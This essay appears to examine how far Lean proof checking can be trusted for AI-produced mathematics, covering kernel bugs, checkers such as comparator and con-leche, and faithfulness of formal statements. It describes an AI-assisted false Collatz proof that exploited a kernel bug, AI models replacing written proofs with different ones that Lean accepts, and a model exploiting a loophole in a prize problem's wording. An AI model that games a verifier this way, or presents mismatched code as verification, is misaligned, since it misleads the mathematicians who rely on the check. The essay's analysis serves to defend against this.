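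Xena wrote the post on 12 November 2026, after OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. For many of those papers, nobody had yet done the tests needed to answer all four questions, though Xena had no reason to think the papers would fail them.

Someone has to read the formal statement to answer the first question, because Lean can compile a misstated theorem just as it can the right one. The other three questions are mostly about software.

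### Code that compiles without proving the theorem

To compile a project, Lean turns its source files into terms and passes them to the kernel. This can take a lot of memory for large projects. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who wrote the Xena post to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. The code compiled after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

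A project can also compile without Lean checking the main theorem. Lean normally starts from one top-level file and follows its references to other files, so it can miss the proof if those references do not lead to the file containing it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks authors to confirm that the build includes that file.

The same guidelines warn against confusing a statement with its proof. The following line compiles:

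```
def surprising : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

A Lean definition can give the name "surprising" to the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it. A careless reader who sees that a file called "RiemannHypothesis" compiles could therefore believe that the hypothesis has been proved. Lean's syntax is also flexible enough that an author can redefine the natural numbers or addition, then prove a line that looks like a famous theorem but has a different meaning.

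### Gaps and extra axioms

An author can fill a gap in an unfinished Lean proof with "sorry", which makes Lean treat the missing part as proved. Lean gives a warning in the file that contains the gap, but another theorem that uses the unfinished one can still show the two blue check marks that indicate a proved theorem.

An author can also add an axiom, even the false premise about azithromycin, and Lean does not ask whether it is true.

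The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, reveals both problems, because Lean treats a "sorry" as an axiom too. An ordinary mathematical proof should list at most three:

- **propext**, by which two statements that imply each other are equal;
- **Quot.sound**, which lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction;
- **Classical.choice**, which provides an object from any collection that is not empty.

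*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows how much this list can matter. It presents a few lines of Lean, displayed with check marks, that appear to prove the theorem. The code uses a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original. The code could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and it derived the theorem from that contradiction.

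The proof used a tactic that runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom, so the kernel was not at fault. `#print axioms` listed this fourth axiom next to the standard three. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and completed it five days later.

### Code that attacks the check

Lean's tactics are programs, so building someone else's proof means running their code. That code could delete files, alter the stored proofs or change how Lean interprets the theorem's statement. Lean's manual describes four checks, each protecting against more than the last.

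| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks | The kernel has accepted a proof of the statement on the screen | The authors of every imported library, and any axioms they added |
| `#print axioms` | Exposes added axioms and gaps anywhere the theorem depends on them | The honesty of those authors |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that code slipped in unchecked | That no code has damaged the computer, forged the stored files or changed the statement's meaning |
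| comparator | Compares the theorem with a separate, trusted copy of the statement | The kernel, Lean's logic, comparator itself, the sandbox and whoever wrote the trusted copy |

Comparator starts from a short file that contains only the statement and was written by someone the user trusts. It builds the suspicious project in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it runs this data through the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the trusted statement. The project author's programs cannot interfere with these checks because the export contains no code to run. Rute had wanted a tool like this so that people would only have to read a short statement and its definitions instead of thousands of lines written by a model.

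### The kernel bug of July 2026

None of these checks helps if the kernel itself accepts a false proof, as it did in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

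Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it contained no "sorry". Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain definitions.

The mistake involved nested inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to construct its members. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because it uses "tree" inside another type, "list". To process such a definition, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that its own construction rules never used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression the author had supplied for it. An author could supply a badly typed expression and use it to prove False, a statement that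 should have no proof and from which every other statement follows.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Ordinary users were unlikely to have encountered the bug, since Lean normally checks such expressions before they reach the kernel. To trigger it, someone had to write a program that bypassed this check and sent the definition directly to the kernel. But *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the Lean Language Reference's release note for the fix, acknowledges that comparator did not protect against the exploit.

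The bug is an undercutting defeater for the disproof, so the Collatz conjecture is as open as it was before.

### Whether a second checker helps

Comparing several kernels is an obvious precaution, and people had already tried it with the Collatz disproof, which also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, Rust. De Moura explains that nanoda had a different bug from the official kernel's. Its developers had fixed that bug only about a week earlier, and the disproof passed an out-of-date copy. The old nanoda wrongly accepted the same expression that the official kernel failed to inspect. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

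The two programs' errors may well have been statistically independent. If each accepted one bad proof in 10,000 at random, both would accept only one in 100 million. That calculation doesn't apply to an author who can look for a proof that exploits both bugs.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, is harsher about independent checking in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He compares it to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He prefers to make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, whereas Isabelle's users derive them from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot create a contradiction.

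Paulson's argument for smaller kernels is strong, since the bug was in the kind of feature he would remove. His case against second checkers looked weaker two days later, when de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further mistakes that an OpenAI researcher had found in Lean's kernel using a specialised AI system. The researcher was deliberately searching for mistakes, so these are not quite the example Paulson said was missing, but they show that a second checker would have stopped attacks based on them.

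How much a second checker adds also depends on how independently it was written. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because the relevant part was copied from the kernel, so it added no protection against that bug.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

By October, Lean came with two kernels that have correctness proofs. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the program and its proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean.

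The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that one can reinterpret Lean's statements as statements about sets so that every accepted theorem is true. The statement False cannot be true under this reinterpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. The proof covers programming mistakes like the one in July, where the logic is sound but the program doesn't follow it.

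A proof about a program's source code does not cover the compiler that turns the code into processor instructions. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking method. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to contain the same bug.

The correctness proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel also checked the proof, so confidence in con-leche depends partly on that kernel. But even if the official kernel had accepted a faulty correctness proof, con-leche would certify a false theorem only if it contained a real mistake and the theorem's proof exploited it.

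### The Riemann hypothesis

The new checkers soon had a very large proof to verify. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which it returns zero. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others are complex numbers whose first component, the real part, is one half. Mathematicians had confirmed this by computer for trillions of zeros, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* recounts, but there are infinitely many.

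On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website claiming that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). He provided the full argument only as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable version. Alpöge had started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

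Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and said his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He expected the Lean code to settle any doubt. A referee could have done little with such an explanation, but Lean's kernel could check the proof without it.

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered each of Xena's four questions. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

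Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. More than a year earlier, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that produced the statement. It is therefore unlikely that anyone worded it to fit what Claude proved.

Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. An error specific to one computer, or a tampered copy, would probably have produced a different file.

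To check which theorem Alpöge had proved, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, so that nothing in his 17 million lines of code could alter its meaning. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that his theorem matched this statement exactly.

The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers written by outside programmers in various languages all accepted the exported proof as valid. The export contained only data, so any malicious code in the original files could not reach the checkers.

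On the first day, Hindustan Times expected the checking to take weeks. It went faster partly because people had done the slowest work in advance. Number theorists had vetted the statement, and developers had written better checkers because of the summer's bugs. Size was still an obstacle. In October de Moura had warned that the existing way to run outside checkers did not scale to the largest projects, and the communities thanked the people who provided resources for this one.

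The list of checkers somewhat overstates how much independent support there was. Con-leche and con-ron use the same checking method, and Claude helped produce both con-leche and the proof it checked. A shared flaw is still hard to imagine, since the official kernel and the outside checkers would have to fail on the same proof. But this overlap is a reason to give more weight to checkers that people wrote separately than to the total number of checkers.

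The certificate also covers less than Alpöge announced. He said his method proves both the classical Riemann hypothesis and the generalised one, which extends the claim to a family of related functions. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis.

A reader who runs none of these programs must trust the people who did. She is still in a far better position than on the day of OpenAI's Yang-Mills announcement, when only five outsiders had the material, because Alpöge's code was public, many people had repeated the checks, and anyone with a powerful enough computer could repeat them too.

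### The Clay Institute's position

By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He told the BBC that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing, as The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports.

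Those rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. They do not mention AI, according to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has moved the hypothesis from its "Unsolved" list to its "Active" list, and that its board can accept a less conventional form of publication if its scientific advisers recommend it. HeadTopics is a doubtful source because it attributes the Lean proof to the late Michael Atiyah.

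The institute's caution is compatible with the communities' full confidence. The communities certified that the theorem is proved, but the institute also has to decide who should get credit and whether mathematicians have accepted the work. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, pointed out that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

Two other researchers released a conventional 940-page proof at about the same time, after 12 years of work, according to GeekWeek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* The Lean certificate gives excellent reason to believe their conclusion, but it does not show that their argument is valid, which mathematicians still have to check by reading the 940 pages.

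### What still has to be trusted

For the Riemann hypothesis, a bug in a single kernel is now a minor worry, because several kernels would have to fail on the same exported file, including two whose checking method comes with a correctness proof. A hardware fault is also a minor worry, because a stray electrical error that corrupts a calculation on one machine would not recur on dozens of others or affect differently written programs in the same way.

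The axioms are a different kind of assumption, because every checker uses them. If the set theory behind con-leche's proof turned out to be contradictory, running more checkers would not help. But ordinary mathematics relies on similar principles, so anyone who doubts the Lean proof for this reason should also doubt many handwritten proofs.

People also have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended conjecture. A comparison tool can confirm that two pieces of Lean code state the same theorem, but it cannot compare either of them with what Riemann conjectured in 1859. In this case, number theorists had vetted the statement before there was a proof, and it was short enough, given Mathlib's definitions, for others to read again.

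## Whether the formal text says what the ordinary text says

Translation fidelity is the degree to which a formal text matches the meaning of the ordinary-language text it stands for. Most formal texts have had much less scrutiny than Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, particularly those a model produced by autoformalisation (translating ordinary mathematics into code that a proof checker can read).

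When a paper comes with Lean code, the code can differ from the paper in the theorem it states or in how it proves it. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs the formal statement to match the one in the paper, and can ignore how the Lean proof works. But a mathematician who hopes to reuse a step of the written proof also needs the two proofs to match.

### Statements with the wrong meaning

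Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. Xena gives a formal version that looks right at first glance:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include 0. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Like the earlier line about 2 + 2 = 5, it still compiles, but nobody could prove it. Requiring a, b and c to be positive would fix it.

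*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives an example in which the ordinary wording is itself incomplete. The extreme value theorem is often stated as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary points, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. The table puts three Lean versions into words and illustrates them with a class of pupils, where the pupils stand for the points of the set and their heights for the values of the function.

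| Version | Claim about a compact set K | The same claim about a class | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | If K has any members, the function is at least as large at one of them as at every other | If the class has any pupils, one of them is at least as tall as all the others | True, and what mathematicians mean |
| B | As in A, but without the condition that K has members | One of the pupils is at least as tall as all the others | False if K, or the class, is empty |
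| C | For every member of K, the function is at least as large at some member | For every pupil, some pupil is at least as tall | True but trivial, because each member can be compared with itself |

The usual English sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty, and the empty set is compact, so B is the most literal translation. Mathematicians assume the missing condition without noticing, so a translator has to express what they mean, which may require adding to what they wrote.

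B and the Fermat code are false, so anyone who tried to prove them would fail and might discover the mistake. C is more dangerous because it has a one-line proof. A project could include C under the name of the extreme value theorem, pass every proof check, and mislead anyone who did not read the statement.

A successful proof can therefore be evidence that a statement is free of some kinds of mistakes, but not all. Xena describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are systems of reversible operations such as the rotations of a cube. About 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library determine what the formal statement means, including definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which belong to none of the regular families. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed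 to have checked those definitions carefully, and describes the proof itself as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

This makes sense for a definition that describes the wrong group, because the right group would then probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were so loose that it included many groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

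### Testing whether two statements are equivalent

Mohammad and Sheikh propose to test a formal statement by its logical connections with other statements. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the ordinary statement and writes "probes", which are related statements that should or should not follow from it. Some probes target a particular mistake, such as a missing condition.
2. A model translates the probes into Lean.
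3. Software spends up to 30 seconds on each attempt to prove that the formal statement implies a probe, or that a probe implies the formal statement.
4. The software compares the results with those expected from the ordinary statement and calculates a score. A low score means rejection, and a middling one means that a person should look.

In one case, the ordinary statement was that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, which roughly means that small changes in the input have small effects across the whole interval. The translation omitted "closed". A probe exposed the omission with the function 1/x, which is continuous on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 but grows without limit near 0.

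The method has a theoretical weakness. Mohammad and Sheikh define a good translation as one that is provably equivalent to the versions competent mathematicians would accept, but any two theorems are provably equivalent. If A is a theorem, then "C implies A" is also a theorem, whatever C is about. Likewise, if C is a theorem, so is "A implies C". By this definition, the trivial version C of the extreme value theorem is as good a translation as A.

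In practice, the software might fail to derive A from C within 30 seconds, which would reveal a difference, but only because the search for proofs is limited. Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63% of the method's false alarms to unfinished searches and suggest that stronger proof tools would fix most of the remaining errors. Stronger tools should reduce false alarms, but a tool that could find every proof would give the same results for all true statements, and the test could then detect only translations that Lean cannot prove.

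The reported results are good. The researchers compared the method with simpler checks on a benchmark in which fixed rules introduced most of the errors. They set the false-alarm rate at about 3%, or 2% for the compilation check.

| Check | Mistranslations caught |
|---|---|
| Does the statement compile? | 11.4% |
| Can the software prove it? | 41.2% |
| Does it match the original when translated back into English? | 58.9% |
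| Does a language model judge it to be right? | 63.3% |
| Does it have the expected connections with the probes? | 89.6% |

These figures come from a short workshop paper with some inconsistencies. The abstract attributes the 41.2% to compilation, while the results section attributes it to provability. The benchmark reportedly has 2,183 pairs of statements, but the published breakdown adds up to 2,132.

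The researchers also tested the method on 384 translations that a model had produced in the ordinary way and that two experts had labelled. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the method scored 0.77 with the experts. The experts scored 0.81 with each other, and a language model acting as judge scored 0.58.

The method did worst on errors about types, such as treating a natural number as an integer. These errors can change a claim considerably, because subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0. The researchers estimate that a single well-aimed probe exposes such an error 31% of the time. If probes failed independently, eight would all miss it only about 5% of the time (0.69⁸). Yet the full method, which shares 32 probes among four kinds of error, caught only 66% of the errors about types. Possible reasons are that probes from one model may share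 blind spots, some proofs take too long, and the score allows a few mismatches to avoid false alarms.

One of the paper's examples shows that a wrong statement can look equivalent to the original. The original theorem is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. That is, if a structure-preserving map sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, it never sends two elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose operations need not be reversible. All the probes gave the expected results, but a separate test of the statement's types detected the change, which the paper treats as a difference of convention. If the translation concerned arbitrary monoids, however, it was false. A counterexample is the map that records only whether a natural number is zero or positive. It preserves addition, since a sum is zero exactly when both numbers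 are, and it sends only 0 to "zero". But it sends both 1 and 2 to "positive", so it is not injective.

### A wrong proof that became a correct one

The formal proof can also differ from the written one when the statements match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level theorem: if x is at least −1, then

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0.

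One deliberately bad proof contains two errors. The first is factorising p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because p(0) is 1 but the product at x = 0 is −1. The second is the claim that neither factor is negative for the permitted values of x, but x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

The researchers gave this argument to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked the model to write it as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a correct proof using the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1. Lean correctly accepted this proof, but anyone who took that as confirmation of the written argument would have been mistaken, because the written argument was flawed and Lean had checked a different proof.

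In their second example, the written proof was correct, but the model still replaced it with a different one. The theorem is about symmetric matrices, which are square tables of numbers that mirror each other across the diagonal. If you multiply such a matrix by itself, the diagonal entries of the result add up to at least 0. The written proof changes coordinates so that all the entries off the diagonal become 0, then adds the squares of the entries on the diagonal. The Lean proof keeps the original matrix and adds the squares of all its entries.

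For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), the written method gives (2 + √5)² + (2 − √5)² = 18. The Lean method gives 1² + 2² + 2² + 3² = 18. Both are sums of squares, so both methods prove the theorem, but Lean has not checked the written method's change of coordinates.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute such substitutions to the usual procedure for autoformalising proofs. The model uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the formal statement. No step compares the reasoning in the code with that in the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, the model can succeed only by departing from it. Substitutions are therefore especially likely when the written proof is wrong, which is when a reader most needs a warning.

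### The Navier-Stokes proof

The same thing happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased model found a proof that it can, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version and its verification. Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean code with the written paper and examined two mismatches in detail.

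The first is in Lemma 8.6, which solves an equation involving a known function F and bounds the size of the solution. F is defined on a torus, which here means a square whose opposite edges are joined. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r, and S for the solution. The two versions are:

- in the paper, ‖S‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in Lean, ‖S‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

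C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The paper uses four more derivatives of F than it controls in the solution, while the Lean version uses five.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both treat F as a sum of waves, with one wave for each pair of whole numbers k, and |k| measuring how rapidly the wave oscillates. The written argument goes roughly like this:

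1. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the size of wave k is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.
2. Solving the equation can multiply that wave by a constant times (1 + |k|).
3. Taking m derivatives of the solution can multiply it by a further (1 + |k|)ᵐ, again up to a constant.
4. What remains is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all k is finite, so the solution's derivatives are bounded.

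The Lean proof uses one more derivative of F and gets an exponent of −4, which also gives a finite sum. Its result is weaker because it assumes more about F to reach the same conclusion. The stronger bound may well be true, and the written argument for it looks reasonable, but Lean has not checked it. F has derivatives of every order in both versions, so the extra one is always available. Using it may affect later steps, depending on how they use the bound.

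The second mismatch is in inequality (10.19), a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations must be identical. It bounds a quantity that depends on the difference between the two solutions' velocities and pressures, in a region whose size is set by R:

- in the paper, (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]
- in Lean, C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

Here B measures the size of the difference in velocity, and A measures how steeply it varies from place to place. The last terms agree, because dividing R^(−3/4) by R gives R^(−7/4). The other terms differ, and only the Lean bound involves A. The paper has an inequality that limits B in terms of A, but removing A from the Lean bound would require one that limits A in terms of B. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

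The proofs of this step also differ. The written proof cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation used here to recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses a different measure of size, which makes the fact it needs about the transform easy to prove and introduces A into the bound. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because its bound holds at every moment, while the paper's holds only at "almost every" moment.

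The paper shows GPT-6 Astra identifying each mismatch in a little over three minutes. The researchers mentioned in their prompts that they were concerned about these passages, and such a leading question might encourage a model to report problems that do not exist. But the researchers themselves also traced both mismatches through the code and the paper. They suspect that there are more, and that OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, has similar ones. They have not yet examined that proof carefully.

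Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but explicitly take no position on whether the written proof is correct. They claim that the Lean code does not guarantee the written proof, which therefore needs the same peer review as any other. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page written proof was technically correct, though they had learned little from it.

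According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is plausible, since one model wrote the paper and another wrote the code. It also fits OpenAI's description of the code as formalisations of the paper's "results", which could mean only the theorems. But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one in the code, which hardly anyone will read. A mathematician who used the bound in Lemma 8.6 in her own work because she thought Lean had verified the paper would then be relying on a false premise, even if the bound is true.

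### Ambiguity and the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Their example is an imaginary textbook that lists equations with whole-number coefficients. Its author picks one, defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, and sets r = 1/(n + 1). The author then remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is obvious if r exists.

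Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. It has a solution for every n (x = n, y = 0), so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r is undefined. A Lean translation of the remark can still compile, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean verifies a statement about r even though the textbook's definition gives r no value.

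A translator that never made this mistake would have to know whether n exists. The researchers prove that this is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

The proof relies on the fact that, for any program, there is an equation in natural numbers with nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. So "there is an n for which the equation has no solution" means "there is an input on which the program runs forever". Even a device that could tell whether any program stops on a given input could not always settle this by checking inputs one at a time, because if the program stopped on every input, there would always be more inputs to check. The proof also shows that no cleverer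 use of the device would work in every case. More complicated definitions in the same style produce even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

The theorem rules out a translator that always either produces a faithful translation or correctly reports that none exists, but it does not show how often real translators go wrong. Programmers can prove that particular programs stop despite the halting problem, and in the example above one line of algebra shows that n doesn't exist. A translator could also decline to answer when it cannot tell, which Bastounis and colleagues accept is sometimes necessary.

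It is also debatable whether a translator needs to know that n exists. Someone can translate "the King of France is bald" into German without finding out whether France has a king. Similarly, a Lean version could begin "if there is such an n", which would make the textbook's assumption explicit without settling whether it is true. The researchers could fairly object that this changes the meaning, since the textbook takes the existence of n for granted. But the added condition is easier for a reader to notice than the default value of 0.

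Both written bounds in the Navier-Stokes proof are clear enough to translate, but the Lean code proves something else, so a problem of this kind isn't needed to explain either mismatch. A developer could discourage such mismatches by requiring the code to include the written bounds.

### The official question and the intended one

Even a perfect translation would not have settled whether OpenAI solved the problem that mathematicians cared about. The Navier-Stokes equations can include an external force, such as gravity. Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem, written for the Clay Institute in 2000, gives four versions of the problem, and version C allows a force. OpenAI's proof starts with a fluid at rest and constructs a smooth force that makes the flow blow up.

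Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up without a force. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears without the force, so OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that question. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem about the equations still open.

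The mathematician Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that led to the solution, defends including a force on the grounds that every known fluid is subject to one. But the force in OpenAI's proof, unlike gravity, follows a contrived formula, and according to Howlett nothing resembling it could occur in the real world.

Howlett says the model found and exploited a loophole. But OpenAI says it gave all four versions to separate groups of AI agents, so the model did not have to discover that a force was allowed. If there was a loophole, it was in Fefferman's wording, and OpenAI pointed some of the agents towards it.

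A reader cannot find this gap by inspecting the Lean code, because it lies between two questions in ordinary language. If she hears that a model has solved "the Navier-Stokes problem" and that Lean has checked the proof, she might conclude that the equations for water break down without an external force. The Lean proof gives her no reason to believe that, even if it states version C accurately.

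### The 722 papers

The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October cover 372 open problems, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Xena estimates that about 38 (13%) of the 290 results that came with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Xena considers the corollary impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and according to Xena, the company seems to have published before some of the formalisations were finished. But a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily assume that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

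Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. About 60% of the papers had no Lean proof, so if retractions had nothing to do with Lean, all three would fall in that group about one time in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). The three also seem to share one error, which would make them closer to one independent piece of evidence than to three.

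A better reason to trust the papers with code is that Lean would reject a proof whose conclusion depended on a wrong sign. This applies only to what the code proves. In the paper on Lech's conjecture, the code proves Corollary 5.4 but not the main theorem, which human referees still have to check.

### What reduces the errors

The most reliable way to avoid wrong formal statements is to build them from definitions that people have already checked. If a theorem needs only Mathlib's definitions, a reader may need to compare just a few lines with the original. According to Xena, any mathematician competent in Lean should spot the error in the Fermat code. But Mathlib does not cover everything. One proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

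Checking by models has a worse record. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other models had done most of the checking that the Lean matched the books. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Lean users soon objected. Meta's paper reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book and found that the system had proved only the parts already in Mathlib. These are forum comments on individual books by people who read the code, not a systematic audit of all 26.

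Mohammad and Sheikh's probes do better in their own tests. Without the probes, 19.4% of a leading system's translations had the wrong meaning. When they had the system produce four candidate translations of each statement, used probes to choose the best, and sometimes asked for a repair, the error rate fell to 10.3%. With eight candidates, it fell to 8.7%.

Probes could also filter finished translations. Suppose a system translates 10,000 statements and gets 19.4% wrong, and the probe performs as well as it did on the benchmark. It would catch about 1,738 of the 1,940 wrong translations and accept the other 202, along with 7,818 right ones. About 2.5% of the accepted translations would be wrong. That may be tolerable for isolated theorems, but in a library a mistaken definition can affect every later result that uses it. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the method to decide what experts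 should read first, not to replace them.

For proofs, the natural remedy is to align the two texts step by step. A developer could require the code to contain each numbered lemma exactly as in the paper and use them in the same order. The model would then have had to prove Lemma 8.6 with four extra derivatives or leave a visible gap. People would still need to compare every lemma with its formal version. The reasoning between lemmas could also still differ, so the steps would have to be small.

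Nobody has reported a success rate for this on long proofs. Bastounis and colleagues say that designing a translator that preserves meaning is a major open problem, and they promise proposals in later papers. They also warn that translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid the difficulty, because someone would have to check that translation too. Models may be able to help find mismatches, as GPT-6 Astra did, but the researchers did not measure how many it misses or how often it reports false ones.

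## Logic solvers applied to questions outside mathematics

Developers have tried to bring some of the rigour of proof checking to ordinary questions, such as whether two drugs interact or an airline owes a refund. They use a solver, which is a program that works out what follows from a set of logical formulas. The usual pipeline has three steps:

1. A language model translates the question and its background into formulas.
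2. The solver determines whether a proposed answer follows from them.
3. A language model, or a fixed template, puts the result into ordinary words.

Only the second step is a mechanical check.

### The two drug answers in a solver

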